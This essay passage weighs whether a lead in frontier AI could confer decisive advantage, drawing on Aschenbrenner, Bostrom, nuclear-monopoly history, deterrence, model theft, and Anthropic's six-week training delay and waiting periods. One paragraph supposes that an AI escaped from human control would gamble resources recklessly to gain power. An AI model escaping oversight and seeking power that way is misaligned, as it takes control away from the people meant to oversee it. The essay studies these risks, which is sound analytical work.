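Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes one of the best-known cases that a large lead could have very large effects. In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of Situational Awareness, he imagines a developer running AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers, soon working at ten or more times human speed. In his scenario, these systems make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, which multiplies effective computing power by at least 100,000. The resulting systems are vastly smarter than people. They solve robotics, make large advances in other sciences within years, and start explosive industrial growth. Aschenbrenner concludes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "would likely provide a decisive military advantage". A later chapter, *the free world must prevail*,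 makes the same claim without the word "likely".

Aschenbrenner compares the step from human-level AI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima did about as much damage as a raid by hundreds of ordinary bombers. Seven years later, the hydrogen bomb was a thousand times as powerful, and a single one could release more energy than all the explosives used in the Second World War.

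He accepts that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the artificial researchers down. He estimates that a million times as much research effort would make progress only about ten times as fast. He also thinks the last parts of an AI researcher's job could take a couple of extra years to automate. His forecast does not depend on an overnight explosion.

Timing is a bigger problem for the military conclusion. Aschenbrenner himself expects the advances outside AI research to take years. If the nearest rival is less than a year behind, it could also have superintelligence before the leader's new industry produced many weapons. The hydrogen bomb is a weak example for the same reason. Bostrom puts the Soviet Union about three years behind the United States in developing it, and that lead did not give the Americans control of the world.

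The argument is stronger if a small amount of new technology could disarm an opponent. For example, an AI might find a way to disable a rival's communications or locate the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles. Finding submarines would still require sensors in the sea, but building those would take far less industry than outproducing a large country. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, but a superintelligent system would be better able to find one than people are.

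### What governments, thieves and rivals could do

A government could take over the leading project. Bostrom expected states to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the US government controlled the bombs they made. Nationalization would limit what the company could do but might make dominance more likely, because a government already has an army, intelligence agencies and the power to tax.

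Officials would first have to notice what was happening. Bostrom thought they might miss it, especially if it happened suddenly or if the subject had become politically toxic. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies would help them notice. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly to protect their intellectual property.

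Officials would also have less time to decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a version of the past century that runs ten times as fast, in which the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

Theft could also take away much of a software lead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and that its defenses now include isolated computing clusters for its sensitive models.

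Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. If both sides ran the same model, the Americans could run about 16 times as many copies. That would matter a lot in a research race, but much less if the thief wanted a single cyberattack or a design for a weapon. During a software explosion, a stolen model would also soon be out of date, so the thief would have to keep stealing newer ones.

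A rival state could threaten the leader before the gap became too wide. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines whether China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. It notes that reaching some threshold a week earlier would not by itself give the United States supremacy, which depends on the gap in capabilities. If China's AI stayed nearly as good, China would probably remain a great power.

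A government that expected to lose everything would have a strong motive to sabotage data centers, or to threaten war if the leader did not slow down or share its technology. Bostrom thought a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an open attack by either on the other would be extremely dangerous. Covert sabotage is more plausible, but it might only delay the leader.

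Nuclear weapons also protect the country that is behind. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would need to be confident of stopping almost every missile fired in return. An AI that was much better at research might eventually design a missile defense that good, but its owner would still have to build and test it. A rival could see some of that work and act before it was complete. Deterrence therefore works better against a slow, visible buildup than against very rapid improvement in AI software that the rival doesn't know about.

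### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country that had tested an atomic bomb. This lead did not give it control of the world or stop the Soviet Union from consolidating its hold on Eastern Europe and, in 1948, blockading West Berlin.

One reason is that the lead was not big enough. The Americans had few bombs at first and needed aircraft to deliver them. The Soviet Union had just survived losing huge areas of territory and much of its industry to the German invasion, so losing several cities might not have defeated it. Its army could also have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe.

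The Americans were also unwilling to use the lead in that way. A surprise nuclear attack would have killed enormous numbers of people and could easily have failed. They tried diplomacy instead, with a plan to put atomic energy under international control. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed because Stalin recognized that America's allies could easily outvote the Soviet side, which would have secured American dominance for a generation.

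Bostrom doubts that an AI acting on its own goals would show such restraint. Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on a coin toss that could double it, because losing everything would hurt more than doubling it would help. A system that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the chance of winning rose to 51%. This concern applies to an AI that has escaped human control. If people still control it, the leading developer might be as cautious as the Americans were.

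Bostrom's other examples fit the same pattern. He compared American and Soviet progress on six technologies, including atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The gaps ranged from about one month to five years, and none led to world domination. Spies and published information often helped the side that was behind, and sometimes it helped just to know that the technology was possible.

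AI differs from these technologies in ways that make a lead both more and less dangerous. AI could help its developer build better AI and advance many other technologies at once, which an atomic bomb could not do. It might also offer ways to win without mass killing, which would remove one of the strongest reasons for restraint. But AI leads are much shorter than the 49 months of the American nuclear monopoly. If AI made technological progress ten times as fast, a five-month lead would be worth about as much as that monopoly, which did not prove decisive.

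### Spending a lead on safety

A leader could also use the extra time to make its AI safer. In February 2025, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei proposed using export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and spending part of that time on safeguards. He argued that neither country could risk slowing down if the two were level.

The lead in late 2026 was much shorter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had written that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By those figures, if American companies used their entire lead over China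 to slow down, they would barely gain the one year at the low end of his range.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and protect its parameters from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move.

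Amodei calls six weeks very substantial. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over China.

Its effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the postponed training run can start with better methods.

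Anthropic's other measure is the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates, which are very uncertain:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
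|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures assume that the developer waits after every improvement throughout the takeoff. Because this slows each turn of the feedback loop, a two-week wait could matter more than a six-week training delay that happens only once.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, so the waiting periods would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow to 85 when only stopping is safe. Even 84 days is generous, because it assumes that Anthropic makes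 no progress during the waits, although it can keep using its older models.

Outsiders can't easily check the training delay, either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to go public, listed as a risk to investors. The essay accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since false statements in such a filing carry legal risks. Anthropic may have given up more by holding back Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei wrote in October that this decision had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

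Häggström thinks that a company on track to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he argues that a pause now would let authoritarian states reach powerful AI first. He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can do more to move others toward safer practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

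A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses invented percentages to examine the case against Anthropic stopping alone. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, compared with 60% if it stops and a rival goes ahead. But stopping might persuade everyone else to slow down. If that would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, stopping is the better choice when it has more than a 29% chance of persuading them. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how likely they are to follow its example.

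Competition makes it hard for any company to be the first to slow down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after finding that a new model was extremely good at hacking. But OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

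The United States may have more room to slow down than its lead suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not train them on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. If American companies held back their models for another six months, Chinese companies would also wait longer to distill them, so the gap might hardly change. The 13-to-14-month estimate relies on scarce evidence about how much Chinese companies gain from distillation.

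A limit on computing power would take away more of the United States' lead, though probably not all of it. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, halving U.S. computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

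Lifland doubts that this is enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead is close to that long, so he favors an international agreement. Political leaders have shown little interest in one. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered Amodei's September proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War tactic. The two governments have taken at least one small step together, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
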